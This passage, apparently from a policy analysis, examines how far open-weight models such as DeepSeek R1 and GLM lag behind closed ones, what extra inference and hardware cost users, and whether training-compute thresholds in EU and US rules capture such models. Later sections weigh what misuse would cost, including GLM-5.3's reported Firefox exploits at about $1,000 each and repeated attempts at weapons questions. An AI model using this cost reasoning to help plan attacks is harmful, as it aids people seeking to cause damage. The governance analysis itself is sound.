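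Two other estimates are close to AISI's. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in a study with 291 tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used a separate cyber index to put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch's general index mixes many subjects, so strength in mathematics can partly make up for weak hacking. This and the difference in dates probably explain some of the difference between four months and six or seven.

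These figures don't show how long open models will take to match Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. In April 2026, AISI found that those two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had seen, and GLM-5.2 had matched neither model.

### One DeepSeek model, five different lags

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged R1-0528 to be "definitely not at the frontier" in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (2025). He thought DeepSeek's next major model, an R2 or a V4, would be more revealing. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI reported on it a week later.

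CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and treated every question like an item in an exam. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ_i is the model's ability, δ_j is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI estimated both sets of numbers from all the results together, then put ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a question that V4 Pro gets right half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

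V4 Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own report had made it look level with models only two months old. The table shows these results next to those from AISI's tests and the Artificial Analysis index:

| Tests | V4 Pro's closest match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in DeepSeek's report | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
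| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI's individual scores help explain the spread. Someone who tested only mathematics and science would have concluded that DeepSeek had caught up, since V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and was one point behind on GPQA Diamond. But it was 17 points behind on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, 14 behind on a set of hacking challenges, and 16 behind on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language.

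CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it is unlikely to have picked the ones where V4 Pro did badly. It also ran the model on its own rented chips and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so faulty hosting can't easily explain the eight-month lag. This also makes the longer lags on private tests in Ihle's data more believable.

The lag would have been shorter, though, if CAISI had given more weight to mathematics and science. It weighted the five subjects equally, and abstract reasoning and cybersecurity had only one benchmark each, so those two tests, on which V4 Pro was well behind, make up about two fifths of the weight.

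R1 earned much of its reputation on mathematics and contest programming. V4 Pro's mathematics scores suggest DeepSeek was still very close to the leaders in these areas 15 months later. On long practical tasks, R1 was already well behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in METR's tests, and V4 Pro was well behind Opus 4.6 in CAISI's. By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek had also lost its lead among open models in at least one field. That summer, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release, though still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

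## How much could users gain by adding their own inference compute?

Someone with R1's weights could raise its scores on hard problems for little money. Taking a majority vote among 64 answers raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%, for about $1.40 per question. That price would not deter a person with one important problem, though a company that answers millions of requests a day could hardly afford it for every request.

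### Ord's claim and its revision

In February 2025, three weeks after R1 came out, Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued that inference scaling could make open-weight models both less valuable to their users and less dangerous. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the ability that came from pre-training for free, because the developer has already paid for it, but they have to pay for long reasoning with every request. A model that needs to reason at length is therefore less attractive than an equally capable one that doesn't. Kidd had made much the same argument about stolen weights a month earlier.

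The claim is conditional on developers putting most of their additional compute into answering requests rather than into training. Ord named o1 and R1 as models that use it for answering, so R1 is a fair test of the claim, though Ord already knew about R1 when he wrote.

That October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) softened the claim, saying he expected inference scaling to "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open weights. He made an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. They don't have to pay for inference at scale, so they can spend heavily on each task, and more models become good enough for their purpose. The February essay had already imagined someone using 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks, but discussed this only as a problem for training-compute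 thresholds.

The gain depends largely on what R1 is compared with. Ord compared a reasoning model with an equally capable model that got all its ability from pre-training, but nobody could download a model like that in January 2025. The closest was V3, which has the same base model as R1 and costs about as much per token to run, but it scored 39.2% on the AIME. Most users could choose R1, use a weaker open model, or pay OpenAI's price for o1. R1's long reasoning added to the cost of running it, but gave users a level of ability that no other open model offered.

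### The hardware

R1's weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter, close to the 688.6 GB that an online catalogue of open models lists as the model's size on disk.

An Nvidia H800 has 80 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 GB, which is slightly too little to hold the model. The instructions in *DeepSeek-R1* use two of these servers, which leaves plenty of room for the working memory that a long chain of thought needs. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips, which have 141 GB each, is enough to hold the model.

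Renting 16 H800s costs $768 a day at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its training costs. That would buy about 350 million tokens of output from DeepSeek's own service, so the rented chips would have to generate about 4,000 tokens a second, all day, to break even. A single person can't create that much work, so renting the chips only makes sense for a busy service or for someone with a strong reason to keep their requests private.

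Compression makes the model smaller by storing each parameter with fewer bits:

| Bits per parameter | Memory for R1's weights | 80 GB chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,342 GB | 17 |
| 8 (as released) | 671 GB | 9 |
| 4 | 336 GB | 5 |
| 2 | 168 GB | 3 |

Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, which makes the model less accurate. The loss is usually small at 4 bits and gets much worse at 2.

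A 4-bit copy of R1 also fits in a workstation with 384 GB or more of ordinary memory and no AI chips. It would run slowly, because to write each token the computer has to read the 37 billion parameters that R1 uses for that token, which take up 18.5 GB at 4 bits. If the memory delivers 400 GB a second, the computer can write at most about 22 tokens a second, and in practice fewer. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem on a set of contest mathematics, so the workstation would need about seven minutes per problem at best. One person with a hard question could tolerate that wait, but the workstation would be far too slow to serve a website with thousands of visitors.

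The distilled models need much less. This table uses DeepSeek's own test results, which probably come from uncompressed models, so the 4-bit copies would do slightly worse:

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote among 64 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 336 GB | 79.8% | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 35 GB | 70.0% | 86.7% | 65.2% |
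| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 83.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 80.0% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 52.7% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model fits on a single high-end gaming card at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090 reads its memory at about 1,800 GB a second, which allows up to about 110 tokens a second, so a chain of 8,793 tokens would take a little over a minute. The model scores about seven points lower than the full R1 on the AIME and nine points lower on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The smallest model falls much further behind, and its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

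### The prices

Most people who used R1 paid DeepSeek, or another company that had downloaded the weights, to run it for them. VentureBeat put o1's price at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, about 27 times what DeepSeek charged. The other hosts' prices come from OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* (2025), a page on a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and from an LLM Stats price list with charts dated January 2026.

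| Service | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 64 answers of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o1) | $15.00 | $60.00 | $38.40 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | $0.55 | $2.19 | $1.40 |
| OpenRouter (R1) | $0.70 | $2.50 | $1.60 |
| Together (R1) | $7.00 | $7.00 | $4.48 |
| Fireworks (R1) | $8.00 | $8.00 | $5.12 |

The last column leaves out the cost of reading the question, which is tiny for a mathematics problem. DeepSeek also cut its input price to $0.14 for text its servers had recently processed, which helps anyone who asks the same question many times.

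These are prices, so they include whatever profit or loss each company makes. o1's $60 price may reflect OpenAI's lack of competitors in December 2024 more than what the model cost to run. Together and Fireworks had no control over R1 and had to compete with DeepSeek, yet they charged over three times as much as DeepSeek for output. So DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient, or willing to earn very little. Even at Fireworks' price, output cost less than a seventh of what OpenAI charged.

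R1 hardly got cheaper. A year after its release, a low-cost host on LLM Stats charged $2.50 per million output tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek had charged at launch. The price of a given level of performance did fall, because developers kept releasing smaller or more efficient models that did as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it fell by a factor of five to ten a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI found that the price per token for equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more costly models, according to *The Price of Progress*, so the newest abilities stay expensive even as today's become cheap.

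### What extra inference bought

R1 sets the length of its own chains of thought. Guo and colleagues tested it on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024, and it solved 61.8% of them with one answer each. It used fewer than 100 thinking tokens for a sum like 1 + 1, under 7,000 for the simple competition problems, and over 18,000 for the hardest.

R1's results don't prove that longer thinking caused its success, because the model chose its own length and wasn't tested with short and long budgets on the same problem. The comparison with GPT-4o, which solved 24.7% of the same problems and wrote 711 tokens on average, is more useful. Voting among 16 answers per problem used more tokens in total than R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score. On the AIME, a vote among 64 answers only raised it from 9.3% to 13.4%. GPT-4o writes each answer independently, so it can't use one to correct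 mistakes in another, while R1 can go back and correct a mistake partway through its reasoning.

A user who downloaded an ordinary model and spent ten times as much on inference would still have gotten much worse results than someone using R1. Most of the benefit came from the training that taught R1 to use a long chain of thought, and DeepSeek paid for that training.

Voting helps a model that already reasons well. With 16 answers per problem, R1-Zero went from 77.9% to 86.7% on the AIME, which removed about 40% of its failures but took 16 times the compute. R1 reached the same 86.7% with 64 answers. The weaker distilled models gained most, with the 7-billion-parameter model rising 28 points to 83.3%, above R1's score with a single answer.

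That last result took a lot of computation. The small model uses 7 billion parameters per token and R1 uses 37 billion, so 64 answers from the small model take about 12 times as much arithmetic as one answer from R1 if the chains are equally long. But a graphics card too small to hold R1 can do the work overnight, which makes the method worthwhile for someone with a small machine and plenty of time.

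AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap between 83.3% and 86.7% is a single problem. With so few problems, it means little that the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 14-billion-parameter model when answers were chosen by vote.

On longer tasks, extra time was a poorer substitute for a better model, since R1 needed 16 hours on METR's AI research problems to do about as well as o1 did in one hour.

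### Where the gains level off

With voting, R1-Zero, R1 and the distilled 70-billion-parameter model all scored 86.7%, or 26 problems out of 30. Guo and colleagues also found that R1 solved 27 problems at least once in 64 attempts and got the other three wrong every time. So voting already gave R1 the right answer to nearly all the problems it could solve.

A vote also fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose that every wrong attempt at a problem gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chances of ending up with the right answer are then:

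| Chance that one attempt is right | Vote among 15 | Vote among 65 | 65 attempts and a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 40% | 21% | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| 2% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% | 73% |

Voting makes a model much more reliable on a problem it gets right 60% of the time. If it gets a problem right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers all agree, voting lowers its accuracy, and a bigger vote lowers it further. In practice, wrong answers usually differ from each other, so a right answer that turns up 40% of the time often wins, though one that turns up 2% of the time almost never does.

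With a reliable way to check answers, one right attempt is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Without a checker, a user can't tell which attempt succeeded, so repeated attempts are mostly useful for programming and mathematics. R1 solved 34% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest questions. With good tests, even a few attempts should raise that figure, although some of the problems are probably too hard for R1.

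A checker doesn't help if the model has no chance of producing a correct answer. Ord acknowledges in his October paper that gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. In February he had pointed out that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research, and that an old model given 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. He also thought the leading companies were making quick progress, and cited o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI without its performance levelling off. Users with a fixed set of weights get few of those improvements, and have to wait for a better open model or do the further training themselves.

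### A million routine requests, or one hard problem

The cost of inference depends on how many requests the user has. A company might use R1 to answer a million customers a day, while a person might give it a thousand attempts at one hard problem.

In one day of ordinary use on OpenRouter, R1 received 32.8 million tokens of prompts and wrote 6.8 million tokens of reasoning and 3.34 million tokens of answers. In the same proportions, a request with a prompt of about 3,200 tokens would produce 1,000 tokens of output, about 670 of reasoning and 330 of answer. The hard problem is allotted 18,000 tokens per attempt, about what R1 used on the most difficult contest questions.

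| | A million routine requests a day | One hard problem, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1 billion a day | 18 million |
| Cost at DeepSeek's price | $3,950 a day | $39 |
| Cost at Together's price | $29,400 a day | $126 |
| Cost at o1's price | $108,000 a day | $1,080 |
| Writing time at 20 tokens a second | 1.6 years for each day's requests | 10 days |

At DeepSeek's price, the company would pay about $1.4 million a year. Reasoning accounts for less of that than one would expect from Ord's argument. If R1 had answered without reasoning, the daily bill would have been about $2,480, so reasoning added roughly 60% to the cost. Most tokens in routine use are in prompts, and simple questions need little reasoning. These proportions come from a single day on one marketplace, and a company with harder questions would pay more.

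Extra inference would be a problem for the company because generating sixteen answers to each request would cost about $63,000 a day, or $23 million a year, and would answer only a few more requests correctly. Ord's February claim fits this case well. Anyone who wants the best possible answer a million times a day has to own or rent a great many chips, and free weights save them only a small part of the total cost. The same limit applies to a country that wants to serve its whole population, which is why chip supply matters so much in the debate over export controls.

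A person with one hard problem pays $39 for a thousand attempts by R1. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. That falls to 63% if each attempt has a 0.1% chance, and to under 10% if each has a 0.01% chance. The price is so low that the limit is almost certainly the model's ability or the checking of its answers.

Checking answers can easily cost more than generating them. If a computer can't test the answers, a human expert has to, and spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 answers takes 167 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs over $8,000, about 200 times the price of generating them.

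This makes one of Ord's examples less convincing. Someone who asks for information about biological weapons can't run a program to find out which of a thousand answers is correct. They would need expertise or laboratory work, and wrong answers could waste months. Longer reasoning might still improve each answer, but making many attempts should help much less than it does in programming or cyberattacks, where the user soon knows whether an attempt worked.

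Kidd's view that only the very wealthy could make much use of a stolen reasoning model is right for a company but wrong for a person with one problem to solve. The $3,000 that o3 cost per puzzle at its highest setting was a poor guide to the cost of ordinary use a few weeks later.

### From servers to gaming cards

The amount of hardware needed to run a capable model also fell quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch compared open models small enough for such a card with leading closed models on four measures, including GPQA Diamond and a ranking based on users' votes.

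A few rows from its data show how fast this went:

| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Not public | 60% | 74% | 43 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% | 74% | 41 |
| R1-0528 distilled into Qwen3 | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% | 42 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Not public | 75% | 84% | 52 |
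| EXAONE 4.0, from LG | July 2025 | 32 billion | 74% | 82% | 51 |

DeepSeek's claim that its larger distilled models matched o1-mini looks fair on these tests. Four months later, DeepSeek got the same scores from a model a quarter of the size. By July 2025, about seven months after the full o1 came out, a person with a gaming graphics card could run a model that scored within two points of o1 on all three tests.

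Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the delay on real work may be somewhat longer. Small models can also store fewer facts, and none of these three tests involves hours of independent work, at which R1 itself had been weak. Still, an individual could get answers about as good as o1's to many hard questions on a machine that cost less than a used car, whereas Kidd's prediction implied that this would take a lot of money.

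### Security tasks at $1,000 each

Better evidence about a few valuable tasks came in October 2026. Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. Epoch told Mozilla, Firefox's developer, about the flaw that the attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it.

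A thousand dollars is a third of what o3 had cost for one abstract puzzle in December 2024, and a working attack on a popular browser is worth far more than that to a criminal or a spy. It is also easy to check whether an attack works. This case is close to the exception in Ord's October paper, and it is evidence against his February claim. The figure probably doesn't include the time the researchers spent setting up the tests, so a criminal without their expertise would have to pay more.

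The users' inference was only part of the reason it worked, and R1 would very likely have failed with the same $1,000. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai paid for that training once, and everyone who downloaded the model benefited.

Extra spending also stopped helping quite suddenly. Epoch spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser, a hundred times the price of one success on Firefox, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 likewise got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in the simulated network attack, although AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, which would have cost at most $219 at R1's launch prices. A stronger open model might succeed against Chrome for much less than $100,000, and its users would not have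 to pay for the training that made it stronger.

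## Did DeepSeek-R1 escape rules based on training compute?

DeepSeek used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, including its base model. That is about a third of the threshold above which the European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and about a thirtieth of the one above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the government. R1 matched o1 on mathematics and contest programming, yet o1 was above the EU threshold, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Lexis+ reports.

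No rules based on training compute applied to R1 when it was released on 20 January 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order that day, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models didn't apply until August. But the EU kept its threshold, and California and New York have since adopted their own, so it matters whether regulators can still use compute thresholds to identify the models they want to examine.

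### What a threshold is for

Regulators can't examine every AI model closely, so they need an easy way to decide which ones deserve attention. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best measure available for this first filter. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts. Cloud companies can check it without seeing the model or its data. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold mostly spares small companies. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a worse model, unless its methods also improve.

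The weakness of rules based on training compute is that compute predicts danger only roughly. More training compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, which usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk. None of these links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They conclude that crossing a compute threshold should mainly trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should determine most of the safety measures.

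The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a model above it has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. The developer can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. US Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^26 operations and only required developers to tell the government about planned training runs, how they protected the weights, and what testers found when they tried to make the model do harmful things.

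*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker (2024), argued that a fixed compute threshold was bound to fail because the relationship between compute and ability changes too fast. On one public leaderboard, the best score from a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer doubled in two years, from about 39% to 77%. Hooker also complained that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. She proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, and a risk index that combines several measures.

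Hooker cited an estimate that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, and took it as evidence that compute thresholds miss a large part of the risk. A few months before R1 came out, Heim and Koessler cited the same estimate but replied that the improvements help large models too. They thought the improvements were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

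### How much compute DeepSeek used

Training on one token takes about six operations per parameter, two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI did the same calculation in January 2025 and rounded the answer to 3 × 10^24.

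DeepSeek later reported that the reasoning stage took 147,000 chip-hours, which gives a better estimate of its compute than Epoch AI's early guess of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and assume that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak. On those assumptions, the reasoning stage took between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

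| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| V3: training on text | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| V3: longer texts (scaled from chip-hours) | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5% |
| R1-Zero, training examples and R1 | 0.3 to 1.0 × 10^23 | 0.3% to 1% |
| **Total** | **About 3.5 × 10^24** | **About 35%** |

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for a 2026 machine-learning conference, also gives 3.5 × 10^24.

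No plausible error in the compute estimate for the reasoning stage would put R1 over the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Even if the chips had run at their peak speed throughout that stage, the total would be about 4 × 10^24. V3 alone would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25, three times as many as DeepSeek reported.

The choice of which parameters to count could make a bigger difference. Hooker pointed out that the rules didn't specify how to count a mixture of experts, the design that V3 uses. Putting all 671 billion of V3's parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's threshold, but would include arithmetic that DeepSeek's chips never did. The Act's threshold applies to computation "used" in training, so the right count is the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses for each token.

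Lawmakers also have to decide which stages of training to count. A recital in the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) lists pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning, which would cover everything in the table. Heim and Koessler wanted to count pre-training alone, since later training usually added only about 1% to the compute and developers repeat it many times. Doing so would hardly change R1's total, but it would miss about half the compute of xAI's Grok 4, because Ord puts that model's post-training at roughly 10^26 FLOP, about as much as its pre-training.

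Distilled models are even harder to catch with compute thresholds. R1's 800,000 training examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for two or three passes takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That is a five-thousandth of the EU's threshold, and it was enough to turn an ordinary Qwen model into one that roughly matched o1-mini. Distillation would push the model over the threshold only if Qwen's own pre-training had already come close to it.

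### Could extra inference close the gap?

In February 2025, Ord proposed a rule of thumb for comparing inference with pre-training, counting both in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, ten times more inference improves performance about as much as five times more pre-training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference.

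R1 would have to make up a gap of about threefold to match a typical model at the EU's line, and about thirtyfold to match one at the US line. To make up a k-fold gap, a user needs k^(1/0.7) times more inference. The 0.7 is itself uncertain, because the studies Ord cites found values from 0.5 to 1:

| Value of one order of magnitude of inference | Extra inference to match a 10^25 model | Extra inference to match a 10^26 model |
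|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude of pre-training | 9 times | 900 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 130 times |
| 1.0 | 3 times | 30 times |

At DeepSeek's launch price, 130 answers of 10,000 tokens each cost less than $3. If the rule held exactly, anyone could have raised R1 to the level of a model at the US line by spending that much per question.

It doesn't hold that exactly, because R1's gains from voting on the AIME had almost run out by 64 answers.

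It is also unclear where to start counting. DeepSeek had already trained R1 to reason at length, and on one set of contest problems it wrote about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's length is typical for a model without reasoning training, Ord's rule would treat this as equivalent to about six times more pre-training. That would put R1 at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold before the user adds anything.

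The same amount of inference can also help some models much more than others. By Ord's rule, a vote among 64 answers should help as much as 18 times more pre-training, but it raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only four points. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score by more than 60 points, using at most 3% of the total training compute. But R1 barely improved on V3 on METR's longer practical tasks. A single exchange rate between inference and pre-training can't account for gains that vary this much by task.

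The multipliers of 5 and 130 are only illustrative. They show that the gap to the EU's threshold was small enough for reasoning to close on some tasks, and that the gap to the US threshold was much larger.

### Did R1 break the thresholds?

Many people thought R1 had escaped these rules. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger might not be better* treats DeepSeek as proof that the assumptions behind compute thresholds are flawed. Caparelli Piochi uses R1 as the main example of "threshold decoupling", in which a model below the compute threshold reaches frontier ability through long reasoning. Ord wrote in February 2025 that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach".

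But reasoning explains only part of how R1 stayed under the EU's compute threshold. V3, which doesn't reason at length, is just as important. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B. V3 performed at least as well with less than a tenth of that compute. So DeepSeek had matched a model trained with almost four times the EU's threshold before it began the reinforcement learning for R1, mainly because V3's design was more efficient.

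Supporters of thresholds had expected efficiency to improve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that better hardware and software would gradually make rules based on compute less effective. Heim and Koessler expected this too, and wanted governments to update their thresholds regularly. V3 is evidence that the 10^25 threshold was going out of date, perhaps faster than supporters had expected, but a government can fix that by changing the number.

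The reasoning stage is a bigger problem for their argument, because they expected post-training to bring only gradual gains, and reasoning training doubled V3's AIME score with very little extra compute. Their forecast about leapfrogging held up well on METR's tasks, but in mathematics and contest programming it looks wrong, or at least much too confident. A more precise judgment is difficult because OpenAI has never published o1's training compute, and the gap between the two models could be threefold or much more.

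Heim and Koessler had also suggested that regulators could lower a threshold by about an order of magnitude as a safety buffer against future improvements in post-training. With that buffer, the EU's threshold would have been 10^24, and R1 would have exceeded it.

By October 2025, Ord had softened his view. He wrote that inference scaling would "complicate" the use of thresholds, but that governments didn't necessarily have to abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models are still likely to be large.

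This reply works if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, because the largest models then remain the most important to monitor, whatever smaller models can do. It is much weaker if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon. Each year, models can reach any given level with less training compute, and R1 showed that this can happen sooner than the trend in pre-training would suggest. A fixed compute threshold would then miss a growing number of dangerous models every year, even if it always covered the most capable one.

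R1's escape from the rules also does no harm if R1 wasn't dangerous. A compute rule fails when it exempts a model that deserved scrutiny, and a high score on school mathematics is weak evidence that R1 deserved it. METR also found R1 weak at long autonomous tasks. But nobody was required to run the tests that might have settled the question before DeepSeek published the weights.

### Should governments lower the line or add other tests?

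A lower threshold would have covered R1, but it would also cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would cover even more, and most of the additional models would come from developers with less money for compliance. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, also argues that thresholds give companies another reason to find ways to use less compute. DeepSeek already had a strong reason to do so because chips were scarce in China.

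European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably already above the compute threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier abilities with less compute (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). He said the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add capability benchmarks. Pinsent Masons pointed out that raising the threshold would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, while lowering it would acknowledge what DeepSeek had achieved.

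Ord suggested two thresholds. The higher one, at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, would apply to every model. The lower one, at perhaps 10^24, would apply only to models with the post-training needed to make good use of long reasoning. R1 would be above the lower threshold. But reasoning training is cheap enough for almost any developer to add, so the lower threshold would soon apply to most new models of that size. It could also apply to a university group that downloads a large base model and trains it for a few hours. Ord acknowledged that the scheme would be more complicated and less clear than a single threshold.

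Counting inference directly would be even harder, because the same weights could be under the threshold for a user who asks for one answer and over it for a user who asks for a thousand. Ord notes that existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas counting inference would mean regulating dangerous uses. Caparelli Piochi proposes instead that developers declare the longest reasoning their service allows, test for dangerous abilities at that setting, and keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses. This could work for o1, which runs on OpenAI's computers, but R1's users choose how many answers to generate. Caparelli Piochi concedes that developers of open-weight models could only disclose a budget in the model's documentation.

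The European Commission can designate a model like R1 as posing systemic risk even if its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, based on criteria that include its number of parameters, its training data and how many people use it. The law firm Fenwick warns in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a company might not escape the rules by distilling a large model into one below the threshold, because the AI Act allows regulators to judge ability by benchmarks. Pinsent Masons thought it "highly likely" that the Commission would at least consider designating an app as popular as DeepSeek's.

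There was a fairly good case for designating R1 under the Act in January 2025. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and R1 had just tied with o1 on several tests and shared first place on Chatbot Arena. But Heim and Koessler read this definition as a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. If they are right, the case weakened as stronger models came out, and by 2026 R1 was far behind the leaders. The Commission would then have to base a designation on R1's users or other effects.

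Designation is also slower than a compute threshold. A developer can estimate compute and notify the regulator before training, while officials can judge a model's abilities only after someone has tested it. For a closed model, a delay of a few months may be acceptable, because the company can still restrict or withdraw the model. DeepSeek published R1's weights the day it released the model, so a later designation could impose duties on DeepSeek but couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

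### Catching the first model

Other defenders of thresholds accept that cheaper models will catch up with the leading ones while staying below the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so regulators should focus on those. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends the threshold as an easy but imperfect way to identify models of concern in advance.

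The EU's compute threshold passes this test for o1 if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Had the rules applied in September 2024, OpenAI would have had to notify the Commission and assess the risks of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, before anyone could download an equivalent. Regulators could have learned how reasoning training affects a model's abilities and used that to decide how to treat later models.

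R1 followed o1-preview by only 4.3 months. That is enough time to run tests and warn people, but probably not to pass a new law or change the threshold. Thresholds that cover only the leader are therefore most useful where defenders can act quickly, for example by fixing software flaws that a model has found.

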